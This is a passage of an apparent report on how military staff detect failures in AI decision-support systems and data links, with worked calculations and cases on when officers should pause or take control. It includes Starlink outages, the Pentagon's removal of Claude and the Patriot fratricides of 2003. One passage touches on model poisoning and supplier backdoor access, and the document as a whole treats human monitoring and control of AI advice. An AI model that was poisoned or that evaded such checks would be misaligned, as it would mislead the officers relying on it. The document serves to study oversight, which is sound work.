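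A complete loss of the link is obvious because the video freezes, but failures that leave the screen looking normal are more dangerous because staff will go on following the system's advice instead of looking for another source. A map draws a vehicle's icon just as sharply whether its position is ten seconds or ten hours old. Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* pointed out in 2019 that a portable AI adviser would be worth much less without fresh data from other units. It would still answer questions just as fluently.

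| Failure | What an officer may see | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Frozen video, error messages | Send a message that the other end has to answer |
| Delay | Events that reach the map after people have reported them by radio | Time a test message of normal size |
| Missing feeds | An unusually quiet area | Count the sensors that have reported in the last few minutes |
| Stale data | Often nothing | Read when a person or sensor last observed the item |
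| False data planted by an enemy | Sudden jumps or impossible speeds, or nothing | Compare the displayed position of the unit with its known position |
| Model changed by an update | New refusals, odd wording, more mistakes, or nothing | Ask questions with known answers |
| Model withdrawn by its supplier or a government | An order, a notice or a new name in the menu | Check the version, then put the known questions to the replacement |

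### Lost and overloaded links

On the night of July 24, 2025, Ukrainian units lost Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, along the entire front for about two and a half hours. They depend on thousands of its terminals for communications and some drone operations. *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (Hunder, 2025) quotes drone forces commander Robert Brovdi, who wrote that crews flew combat missions without a video feed. Ukrainian forces valued Starlink partly because it had withstood Russian jamming, but this outage was caused by a fault on the supplier's side. A SpaceX vice president blamed the "failure of key internal software services" (Protz, 2025, *Starlink back online overnight*). The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations* reports that the network failed along the front again some time later and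 began to recover after 34 minutes.

The founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that combines video from thousands of drone crews, told Reuters that without the internet "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone". Brovdi's account suggests this is too strong, since some crews kept flying. Neither said how many missions the outage stopped or spoiled.

A dead link is easy to notice, but its cause is harder to find because a broken terminal, enemy jamming, a supplier's outage and a deliberate shutdown can look the same on the screen. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk, SpaceX's head, had ordered a shutdown of Starlink in part of Ukraine during a 2022 offensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Any of these causes would cut off the video that sea-drone crews use to classify targets, a dependence that a research fellow described in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of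 Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025).

An officer can narrow down the cause by asking others over a different radio. If the terminal next door works, the fault is probably in the officer's own equipment. If every terminal in the sector is down but units 50 km away are connected, jamming is more likely. If those units have lost the service too, a failure at the supplier is the most likely cause.

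A link can also fail because too many machines are using it. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on internal US Navy documents about tests of uncrewed boats off California. In April 2025, Starlink struggled to provide a solid connection when operators controlled several boats and flying drones at once. In its report on those tests, the Navy also blamed radios and a network system from other companies. In August, a global Starlink outage left two dozen boats drifting for almost an hour. Operators lost contact in further tests that summer, and the documents give no clear cause.

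The April tests show why a link check should resemble real traffic. A short message may cross an overloaded link in a second while video waits in a queue, so a unit that tests only with short messages will think the link is working properly. The unit should also test with as many machines connected as it plans to use. The simplest check for delay needs no software. A patrol radios that it is crossing a bridge, and an officer times how long the patrol's icon takes to reach the bridge on the map.

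Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Reuters that Starlink's benefits outweigh the risk of an outage. He may well be right, because a unit without the service would have no video at all. But his argument covers outages that people notice. An officer who doesn't know that the picture is four minutes late can't allow for the delay.

### An empty area on the map

A map with no enemy vehicles in a valley may mean that the valley is empty or that nobody is watching it. Many sensors send a message only when they detect something, so a broken sensor looks the same as a working one that has detected nothing. Engineers solve this by having each sensor send a short signal, known as a heartbeat, at fixed intervals. If the heartbeats stop, the software can mark the sensor as silent.

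A sensor status display should shade the areas that no working sensor covers, as well as giving the total number reporting. Suppose that 28 of a unit's 40 ground sensors have sent a heartbeat in the past five minutes. If the 12 silent sensors are all in the same valley, the unit has lost its entire view of one approach, but a figure of "70 percent reporting" would not show this. A heartbeat shows only that a sensor has power and a connection, so someone should also occasionally drive a vehicle past a few sensors to check that they detect it.

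### What a ten-minute-old position means

In an invented example, a map shows a friendly vehicle 3 km from a building that an officer wants to strike. The vehicle can drive at 30 km/h, and its last report is 10 minutes old. The distance it may have covered since then is its speed multiplied by the age of the report:

30 km/h × 10/60 h = 5 km

The vehicle could be anywhere within 5 km of its icon, an area of about 79 square kilometres that includes the building. Its satellite receiver may have measured the position to within ten metres, and the icon looks that exact, but the measurement is ten minutes old. The map is unsafe for avoiding friendly fire, although it may still be good enough for planning a fuel delivery.

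The officer can also work out how fresh a report needs to be. If d is the distance between the icon and the target, s is the safe distance from the explosion and v is the vehicle's top speed, the greatest acceptable age is:

t = (d − s) / v

With a safe distance of 500 metres, this gives 2.5 km ÷ 30 km/h, or five minutes. The vehicle keeps moving until the weapon lands, so the five minutes must include approval and flight. If those take two minutes, the report can be at most three minutes old when the officer decides. If the vehicle can do 60 km/h, that limit drops to 30 seconds.

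This is a worst case, because few vehicles drive in a straight line at top speed, and one that has stood beside a field hospital all morning is probably still there. A probable location is enough for most staff work but not for dropping a bomb nearby, so the officer in the example should call the crew and ask where they are.

The calculation depends on each report carrying the time when the receiver measured the position. If headquarters instead stamps reports on arrival, a message that spent nine minutes in a queue will look new. Some tracking software also moves an icon along its last known course between reports. This is useful if the map marks the position as an estimate, but without that mark the moving icon looks like proof of a working link.

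### Jammed receivers and planted positions

Russian jamming in Ukraine has disrupted weapons as well as communications. In 2023, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and described electronic warfare as a major cause. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite navigation, hit its target 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it and only 6 percent after six weeks of Russian adaptation. A gun crew could enter correct coordinates, fire normally and see nothing wrong on the screen, but they could detect the problem by counting hits and misses.

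Jamming drowns out a signal, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. In June 2017, satellite receivers on about 20 ships in the Black Sea placed them at an airport on land. The captains could see that they were at sea, but a distant headquarters would have had only the false positions. A unit can detect this kind of spoofing by regularly going to a surveyed point, such as a marked crossroads, and comparing the position the system gives with the point's known coordinates. The test covers only the receivers at that place, so units elsewhere need to make their own comparison.

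An enemy can also insert false reports without tampering with anyone's receiver. In June 2021, ship-tracking websites showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate leaving Odesa and sailing almost to Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in Crimea. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported in USNI News that webcams showed both ships still in port. The false tracks had plausible speeds and routes, so a filter for sudden jumps would have accepted them, and exposing them required evidence from another source, such as the webcams.

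Comparing coordinates with one's own position can also catch an honest mistake. Near Kandahar in December 2001, an American air controller changed the battery in a handheld satellite receiver while calling in a strike. According to The Washington Post, the device then displayed its own position instead of the target's, and the controller passed it on. The bomb killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies. The receiver had worked as designed, and its display looked normal. Checking the coordinates on a map would have stopped the strike, as would software that refused any target coordinates within a few hundred metres of the sender.

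### A model that changes after an update

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one that sent requests to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model at first and 16 percent in the worst hour, almost four weeks later. Users complained, but their complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback. The company's own tests missed the problem, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

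Some signs were obvious, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer, which came from a second fault, but most were not. Once a wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-up questions too. One officer using such a service could therefore have received poor answers for an afternoon while a colleague at the next desk noticed nothing, and both would have described the service correctly. These figures come from a commercial service. On Amazon's platform, through which other organisations use Claude, the misrouting peaked at only 0.18 percent.

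A product's advice can also get worse while the model inside it stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in the surrounding software. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model to write shorter answers. The company's first tests did not reproduce the problems. A broader set of tests later showed that the instruction to write shorter answers had lowered performance by 3 percent.

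Armed forces can't rely on suppliers to notice when a model has degraded, because suppliers may not know how officers use it. According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, Anthropic learned only afterwards that the military had used its tools to plan the January 2026 raid into Venezuela. One company official worried most that nobody at Anthropic had validated the model for compiling target lists.

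The unit's own test is a set of questions with known answers. The questions should resemble the unit's daily work, such as "Which of these three reports mentions a bridge?", and should change each time. Staff should ask each one in a new session, because in a fault like the one in August 2025, 20 questions in one conversation could all go to the same server. With 20 separate sessions, the chance that at least one reaches a faulty server is 97 percent when the fault affects 16 percent of requests, but only 15 percent when it affects 0.8 percent. Even then, the test may miss the fault, because an affected answer can happen to be right.

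A unit cannot detect small declines in a model's accuracy. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing a drop from 90 to 87 percent correct, testers would need about 1,800 questions before the change and 1,800 after it. For a drop from 90 to 70 percent, they would need about 60 each time. A headquarters can run the smaller test after every update, while the larger one is a job for a central test office.

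### The removal of Claude from Pentagon systems

On February 27, 2026, one day before the war on Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to drop two contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Trump gave the military six months to phase the model out, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company did not want to deprive troops of important tools during major combat operations (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On March 6 the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by September 2.

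The Pentagon took months to move off Anthropic's AI tools. Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the tools in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On September 10, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that the classified systems were about 90 percent transitioned and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

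Claude's withdrawal was obvious, but the changes that come with its replacement are harder to notice. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models is simple, but users spend months learning where a particular model goes wrong. In *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, worried that the risk of such bias would be somewhat higher early in the transition, because staff would look for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. A unit could reduce this risk by testing both models on the same questions with known answers while it still has both, and giving reviewers a list of the questions that only the new model gets wrong.

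Michael told reporters that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. He gave no error rates, and users may prefer a model that makes more errors. His sounder point was that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. A second approved model gives users a replacement for the first and something to compare it with.

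The dispute also raised the question of whether a supplier could secretly sabotage a model in service. Michael had spoken in March of a "rogue developer who could poison the model". But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access to Claude once it is running in a national security system. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Anthropic filed a further petition in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s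 Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case.

Both rulings suggest that the danger for an officer comes when a new version of a model arrives. If the supplier can't reach a model after delivery, its changes come with new versions, and the time to test each one is before the staff rely on it. The California court also describes a milder form of the problem. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version instead of the government one. A sudden run of refusals is a reason to check which version is installed.

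### False alarms

Each of these tests will sometimes report a fault that isn't there. If software checked each of US Central Command's 179 data sources every five minutes and one check in 1,000 wrongly reported a failure, the duty officer would get about 52 false alarms a day, or one every 28 minutes. If the software waited for two failed checks in a row before alerting the officer, and the false results were independent, there would be a false alarm about every 19 days. But a real failure could then take ten minutes to show up instead of five.

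People stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong, which is known as alarm fatigue. In a study published in 2014, Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days. They examined 12,671 warnings of irregular heartbeat and found that 89 percent were false. In a 1995 laboratory experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most participants' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that were true. If one warning in ten is real, people who behave this way will ignore most of the real ones too.

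False alarms do not always have this effect. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined almost 500 collision warnings from American air traffic control centres. Nearly half were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore a real one. Controllers could see the aircraft on their own displays and had often acted before the warning sounded. This suggests that officers will tolerate more false alarms if they can check each one in seconds. An alert about an old vehicle position should therefore show the time of the last report and the crew's radio call sign.

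The threshold also matters. Suppose a model normally answers 95 percent of a unit's known questions correctly, and staff ask it 20 of them every morning.

| Rule for raising the alarm | False alarms | Chance of catching a drop to 75 percent that day |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more wrong answers | About one every two weeks | 91% |
| Four or more wrong answers | About one every two months | 77% |
| Three or more wrong, then three or more wrong again in 20 new questions | About two a year | 83% |

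Asking a second set of questions gives fewer false alarms than raising the threshold and catches more real failures. The second set means another 20 questions for the staff about once every two weeks.

Warnings also lose their value when they cover too much. If every record for a country carries the same notice about old data, as with the warnings that commanders bypassed before the Minab strike, an analyst can't tell which record to open first. A better display might draw a circle around each friendly vehicle near a proposed target and let it grow as the vehicle's last report ages, so that no alarm is necessary. If the map showed 200 vehicles, circles around all of them would soon cover everything, and officers would switch them off.

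Exercises can show which warning signs people notice. In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division practised with the Army's new command network, NGC2, under cyber and electromagnetic attacks modelled on real threats, according to the U.S. Army. The announcement gives no figures for how long soldiers took to notice that something was wrong. An instructor can measure this by secretly freezing one video feed, delaying another feed by five minutes and moving a friendly icon by 2 km, then timing how long the staff take to report each fault. If they spot the frozen video in 20 seconds but never notice the moved icon, the unit needs to practise checking the positions of friendly forces.

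## Deciding when an officer should take control

An officer who notices a frozen feed or a run of wrong answers must then choose among four ways of handling the system's advice.

| Choice | Example | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Staff keep using a fuel-planning tool while a drone's video feed is down | The fault does not affect this advice |
| Continue with limits | Staff accept proposals for fixed targets but not for vehicles | The fault affects a known part of the advice |
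| Pause | Nobody acts on new proposals for 15 minutes while a technician looks for the cause | Waiting costs little and may reveal what is wrong |
| Take control | Planners match weapons to targets by hand while the software still sorts images | The fault will last and people would do the task better |

Taking control means that people make decisions the system had been making or proposing, or do tasks it had been doing. With a decision-support system, an officer already makes the final decision, so taking control mostly means doing the work that comes before it, such as searching images or ranking targets.

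An officer can take over one task and leave the rest to the software only if its designers made that possible. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Before signing the contract, a buyer should therefore ask which functions a user can switch off separately.

### The decision rule

People should take over when the errors they prevent outweigh the harm done by working more slowly. Let s be the system's error rate, h the error rate of people doing the same task, E the cost of an error and D the cost of the delay that people add to each decision. The average cost of a decision is sE with the system and hE + D with people. Taking control pays when the first is larger, which gives:

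s − h > D / E

Suppose that people err 6 percent of the time and that the delay from having them decide does 2 percent as much harm as an error. The threshold for taking over is then a system error rate of 6 + 2 = 8 percent. If the system errs 10 percent of the time, it makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions. People would make 60, and their delays would do as much harm as another 20, so they should take over. If the system errs 7 percent of the time, they should leave it running, even though they are slightly more accurate.

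The threshold for taking control depends heavily on the task. It is close to 6 percent for a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, because delay does almost no harm. If a missile will land in a minute, a delay might do half as much harm as an error, which would raise the threshold to 56 percent.

The rule also needs a realistic estimate of how well people perform. Brigadier General Ross Coffman told a 2019 conference that soldiers scanning through a gunsight detect only 80 to 85 percent of what is there, according to Breaking Defense. The human score from DASH-3 would be unsuitable because those planners were doing unfamiliar work.

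### The cost of switching

People who suddenly take control do worse at first. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) cites considerable evidence that operators who have only been monitoring a system are slow to notice trouble and slow to resume control. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote the paper as an account of 35 years' work on the Patriot air-defence system.

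Suppose that people err 12 percent of the time in their first 20 decisions and 6 percent after that, while the degraded system errs 9 percent of the time. Leaving delay aside, the expected errors are:

| Decisions remaining | Errors if the system continues | Errors if people take over |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 7.2 |

The poor start causes 20 × (12% − 6%) = 1.2 extra errors. After that, people's error rate is 3 percentage points lower than the system's, so taking over reduces total errors only if more than 1.2 / 0.03 = 40 decisions remain. If we add back the 2 percent penalty for delay, people's advantage shrinks to 1 point per decision and the break-even point rises to 120 decisions.

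The officer therefore has to estimate how long the fault will last. In a cell that makes 20 decisions an hour, 40 decisions take two hours, so if a technician can fix the fault in 30 minutes, a pause or a temporary limit is usually better than a takeover. Practice changes the calculation more than any other measure. If regular manual work cut people's early error rate from 12 to 8 percent, they would do better than the system, which has a 9 percent error rate, from their first decision, ignoring delay.

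### Unequal harms, unknown rates and the law

The rule treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose that a system makes 70 errors in 1,000 decisions and people make 80. Twenty of the system's errors would kill civilians, compared with five of the people's, and the rest would only let a launcher escape. If the commander counts an error that kills civilians as heavily as ten that let a launcher escape, the system's total is 50 + 200 = 250 and the people's is 75 + 50 = 125. The people should then take over, although they make more errors. The weight of ten is a moral judgment, and the commander should make it before the fault occurs. Some commanders will reasonably refuse to choose a number and will instead keep people in charge of any decision that could kill civilians.

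A second difficulty is that nobody knows the error rate of a system that has just started to fail. If it gets three of 20 known questions wrong, the best estimate is 15 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 36 percent, a range that includes the 8 percent threshold. When a delay would do little harm, the officer can pause and ask the system more known questions.

A problem that makes the software less accurate may make people less accurate too. People can take over with their usual accuracy if the model is faulty but the data are sound. But if they plan from the same out-of-date map as the software, they will make the same mistakes, and taking control will help only if they have another source.

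The law of war also limits how far an officer can rely on a system's average accuracy. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those in charge to verify targets and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. An officer who sees children in the yard has to stop the strike, even if the system is wrong only once in 1,000 cases.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

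During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces twice changed who controlled the Patriot missile system, each time after it had shot down a friendly aircraft. Patriot is a weapon rather than a source of advice, but these changes are relevant because forces made them during a war. The system needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

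The first loss was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait before dawn on March 23, local time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because a power failure had disabled its equipment without warning its crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of query that all coalition aircraft used. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

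The crew could see very little beyond that symbol. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. According to the inquiry, a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. The inquiry also criticised the computer's criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

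Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British inquiry says about a minute, and adds that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), the Army Research Laboratory's review, gives less than ten seconds, the figure ARI uses to argue for a minimum pause. The two figures may be measured from different moments. If the British figure is right, the crew had time to wait, and waiting would probably have saved the aircraft.

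Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a second look before each launch.

On April 2, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor had no missile to hit, but its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the strike killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

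Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), describes the launch differently. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all took the jet for a missile, and each group's report made the others more confident. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire, but in both, people believed there was a missile when there was none. The two batteries used the same kind of system, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

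Under the standby order, which was meant to put a person back in control, a command that sounded like preparation became the decision to fire. A commander who changes a control arrangement in a hurry should have the crews rehearse the new one at least once, with someone asking at each step what the machine will do next.

After the second loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, required the batteries to get specific approval for each engagement, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for that. Hawley writes that the restriction took Patriot "out of the fight". No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm it would have done.

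### Whether human control would have saved the aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended more operator control of the Patriot missile system. It found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but the system engaged only nine enemy missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, even a very rare mistake was likely to hit a friendly aircraft eventually. The panel still called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths.

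Hawley counts 11 engagements by American units, of which two, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. The other nine were against ballistic missiles, so the Tornado was the only object that a crew engaged as an anti-radiation missile. An officer who applied the decision rule to each task separately might have left ballistic missile defence automated and required a second source before any launch against a supposed anti-radiation missile. That requirement would have covered the Tornado but not the F/A-18, which the system had reported as a ballistic missile.

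The crews probably could not have used more control well. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". The British inquiry found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. In a 2006 test of new software and a new command arrangement, Hawley and colleagues still saw frequent errors of the same type and found the test unit's training inadequate. Operators who have only the computer's symbol to go on, and have learned to trust it, will usually make the same decision as the computer.

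On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. Both aviators ejected and survived. As with the Vincennes in 1988, the captain decided to fire. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports the Navy's findings that the ship's data link had been failing for weeks and that the sailors on watch did not know the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft was not working. Investigators judged the decision wrong based on the information available to the captain, but they also blamed poor training and the ship's limited time with its group, only seven of the previous 45 days.

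In the Tornado's case, putting a person in charge would probably have helped if that person had also had a link to headquarters and permission to wait, but would have changed little otherwise. The Gettysburg had a person in charge and still fired, partly because nobody had told the watch team that its equipment was unreliable.

### Fixed triggers and the officer's discretion

A commander can let the officer on duty decide when to take control, or set a trigger beforehand, which is a condition that obliges the officer to act. For example, the commander might require the officer to pause all strike proposals near friendly forces when the position feed is more than three minutes old.

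The best argument for triggers is that people are bad at judging when to take control. According to Hawley, Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre, described a Patriot operator's shift as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An officer who has trusted a system for months will tend to wait for further signs that it has failed. A trigger doesn't require that judgment, and an auditor can later check whether the officer obeyed it. Annett and Giordano want enforced reviews for systems that act under supervision, because they expect supervisors to slip into passive monitoring.

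Discretion works better than triggers for problems that nobody foresaw. Probably nobody would have written a trigger for radar interference that looks like a missile. Triggers also produce false alarms, and an enemy who discovers one can set it off on purpose. If a unit reverts to manual planning whenever its link drops for five minutes, an enemy can slow it down by jamming the link. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023) warns that red lines on the risk a trusted subordinate may accept can make the subordinate slower to react. But it also states that subordinates may not accept more risk than their commander allows.

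The Patriot cases partly support both sides. The battery that shot down the Tornado lacked communications equipment, an obvious fault that existed before the aircraft took off. A trigger such as "no launch in self-defence without a second source while the battery lacks its own link" would have applied all night, but it would have put the crew at risk from a real missile. In the F/A-18 case, an officer needed to understand what the order would do.

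The two approaches can be combined by letting the trigger set the latest moment for action and leaving officers free to act earlier. Like the limits on a tool's use, the trigger should depend on things the staff can observe, such as the age of a feed. An order might read:

An officer should pause proposals for strikes within 5 km of friendly forces when the position feed is more than three minutes old. If the model's version changes without notice, an officer should pause all target proposals until staff have tested it. After 30 minutes without contact with headquarters, the senior targeting officer present should decide which tasks people will take over. Any officer on duty may pause the system or take control sooner. An officer who continues despite one of these conditions should record the reason.

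This arrangement suits offensive planning, where a needless pause usually causes only delay. In defence against incoming missiles, a needless pause can kill the people under attack, so a trigger there should start a less drastic step, such as calling a second operator to the screen. Annett and Giordano similarly propose adjusting a system's autonomy to the mission, with deeper human involvement where the risk is high and more autonomy, with safeguards, where time is short.

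### Who holds authority when a unit is cut off

The last part of that order relies on mission command, the principle that subordinates act on their commander's intent without waiting for new orders. The commander says what to achieve and why, and subordinates decide how. U.S. Air Force doctrine expects airmen to carry out missions when isolated from higher decision-makers. It also lets commanders delegate authority permanently, for a limited time, or only under stated conditions.

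Blice and Walker (2025), in *Conditions-based authority empowers Airmen*, describe how an aircraft maintenance group in Hawaii delegated authority in peacetime. The commander issued a directive listing the authorities the unit was willing to delegate, so maintainers knew which decisions they could make and under what conditions. A targeting cell could use the same kind of list to state who may suspend a tool, take over its tasks or approve a strike once contact is lost. *Planning to Fail*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, proposes letting cut-off units temporarily assign targets to forces and match weapons to those targets if the air operations centre stopped working.

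An officer who is cut off from command gains no new legal powers. Air Force Times' *Airmen need more trust, autonomy to win next wars* (2023) quotes the Air Force as saying that mission command gives subordinates no authority to act outside their commander's legal authorities. If the commander could not lawfully approve a strike, a captain whose radio has failed can't approve it either. The captain also can't assume a power that the commander could have delegated but chose to keep.

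Keeping too much authority at the top can also be dangerous. In March 1994, Bosnian Serb artillery fired on French peacekeepers near Bihać. Two NATO aircraft arrived within minutes of the request for help, but the United Nations representative who had to approve an attack took several hours to decide while seeking a political solution. By the time approval came, the aircrews had trouble finding the targets again, and commanders cancelled the mission. Many French soldiers were injured in the meantime. The U.S. Air Force uses the case to argue that withholding authority can be riskier than delegating it. This delay happened even though the links were working well enough to carry the request, and a unit whose link has failed might never get an answer.

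In *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, Galey (2026), a US Air Force major, proposes as a general rule sharing information as widely as possible and keeping decisions as close to the action as the risk allows. In the Battle of Britain, radar stations and observers supplied a shared picture of German raids, while local sector stations decided when to send up fighters. During the Normandy landings, Allied headquarters set the priorities, and subordinate air commanders redirected fighter-bombers without asking for permission each time.

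This formula's weakness is that a failed link cuts off information as well as orders. The Tornado battery had authority to fire in self-defence but almost no access to the common operating picture. Any unit that keeps its delegated powers after losing its data will be in the same dangerous position. Delegated authority should therefore shrink as information ages. A cut-off unit might keep the power to defend itself and to strike what its own observers can see, but lose the power to strike buildings on a list it can no longer check.

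Units also have to practise making these decisions. General Stephen Townsend, a senior Army leader, admitted that many soldiers find mission command "confusing or insincere" because practice differs from doctrine, according to Joint Base Langley-Eustis, an American military base. AI could widen this gap. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, expect AI to help front-line commanders by sending them only the information they need, but warn that senior leaders with a clear view of the battlefield may try to supervise every tactical decision. An officer whose general has approved every target for six months will be poorly prepared to decide alone when the link fails.

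### When the link fails: hold fire or let local software go on

Mission command relies on a person understanding the commander's intent, but a unit may also have software on a vehicle or ship that keeps running when the link fails. In 2019, Brigadier General David Kumashiro of the US Air Force suggested that an AI program could embody part of a commander's intent, Breaking Defense reported. If such software loses contact, some people would have it hold fire and hand its tasks to humans, while others would let it continue within limits set beforehand.

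The best reason to hold fire when the link fails is that the software's information may be outdated or false. A ceasefire may have started, or a family may have moved into the building since the last update, and nobody can send a correction. An enemy may even have cut the link to feed the software false data. People on the spot can look out of a window or ask a neighbouring unit. If they cannot verify the target either, they can choose to do nothing, and a missed strike is usually easier to remedy than a wrongful one. Holding fire also leaves a named person responsible for each attack.

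Those who would let the software continue reply that if a force holds fire whenever it loses contact, the enemy can disable its defenses with a cheap jammer instead of many missiles. Attacks can also come too fast for people to handle. Hawley, who is otherwise pessimistic about automation, accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators and that such attacks clearly require a high level of automation. In these cases, delay can do as much harm as an error, and the decision rule implies that people should almost never take over. A local sensor may also have more current information about the threat than anyone in the unit.

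In *Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) partly support this side. They argue that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer enough, because AI is spreading through all the work of command and closer oversight of the technology will not by itself prevent misuse. They would rather train commanders to judge when to trust a system. Their argument supports better preparation, but it does not show that software should choose whom to attack while nobody can reach it.

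The two sides often have different tasks in mind. A crew defending a ship can see an incoming missile on its own radar, while a cell working through a list of buildings depends on distant sources to know whether each one is still military. If the link fails, it makes sense to let automated defence continue for a limited time and within a limited area, but to stop strikes on the listed buildings. The Gettysburg case shows that even ship defence needs some outside information, such as the positions of friendly aircraft, so before the link fails, the crew should know which aircraft are due back.

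Software that only gives advice can keep running in both cases, as long as every recommendation shows the time of the last update. For example, it can still sort images from the unit's own drones, because those images do not pass through the failed link.

The decision rule can help set a time limit for relying on a local tool after its link fails. Suppose the tool errs 4 percent of the time when the link fails, and its error rate rises by 2 percentage points each hour as its data age. People in the cut-off unit, using their own observers, err 10 percent of the time, and the delay is again 2 percent as harmful as an error. The threshold for taking control is then a 12 percent error rate, which the tool reaches after four hours. The unit could find its own figures by disconnecting the tool in an exercise and checking its advice every hour. It should keep the result secret, because an enemy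 who knew the limit would know how long to keep jamming.

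## Handing over, working without the system and returning to it

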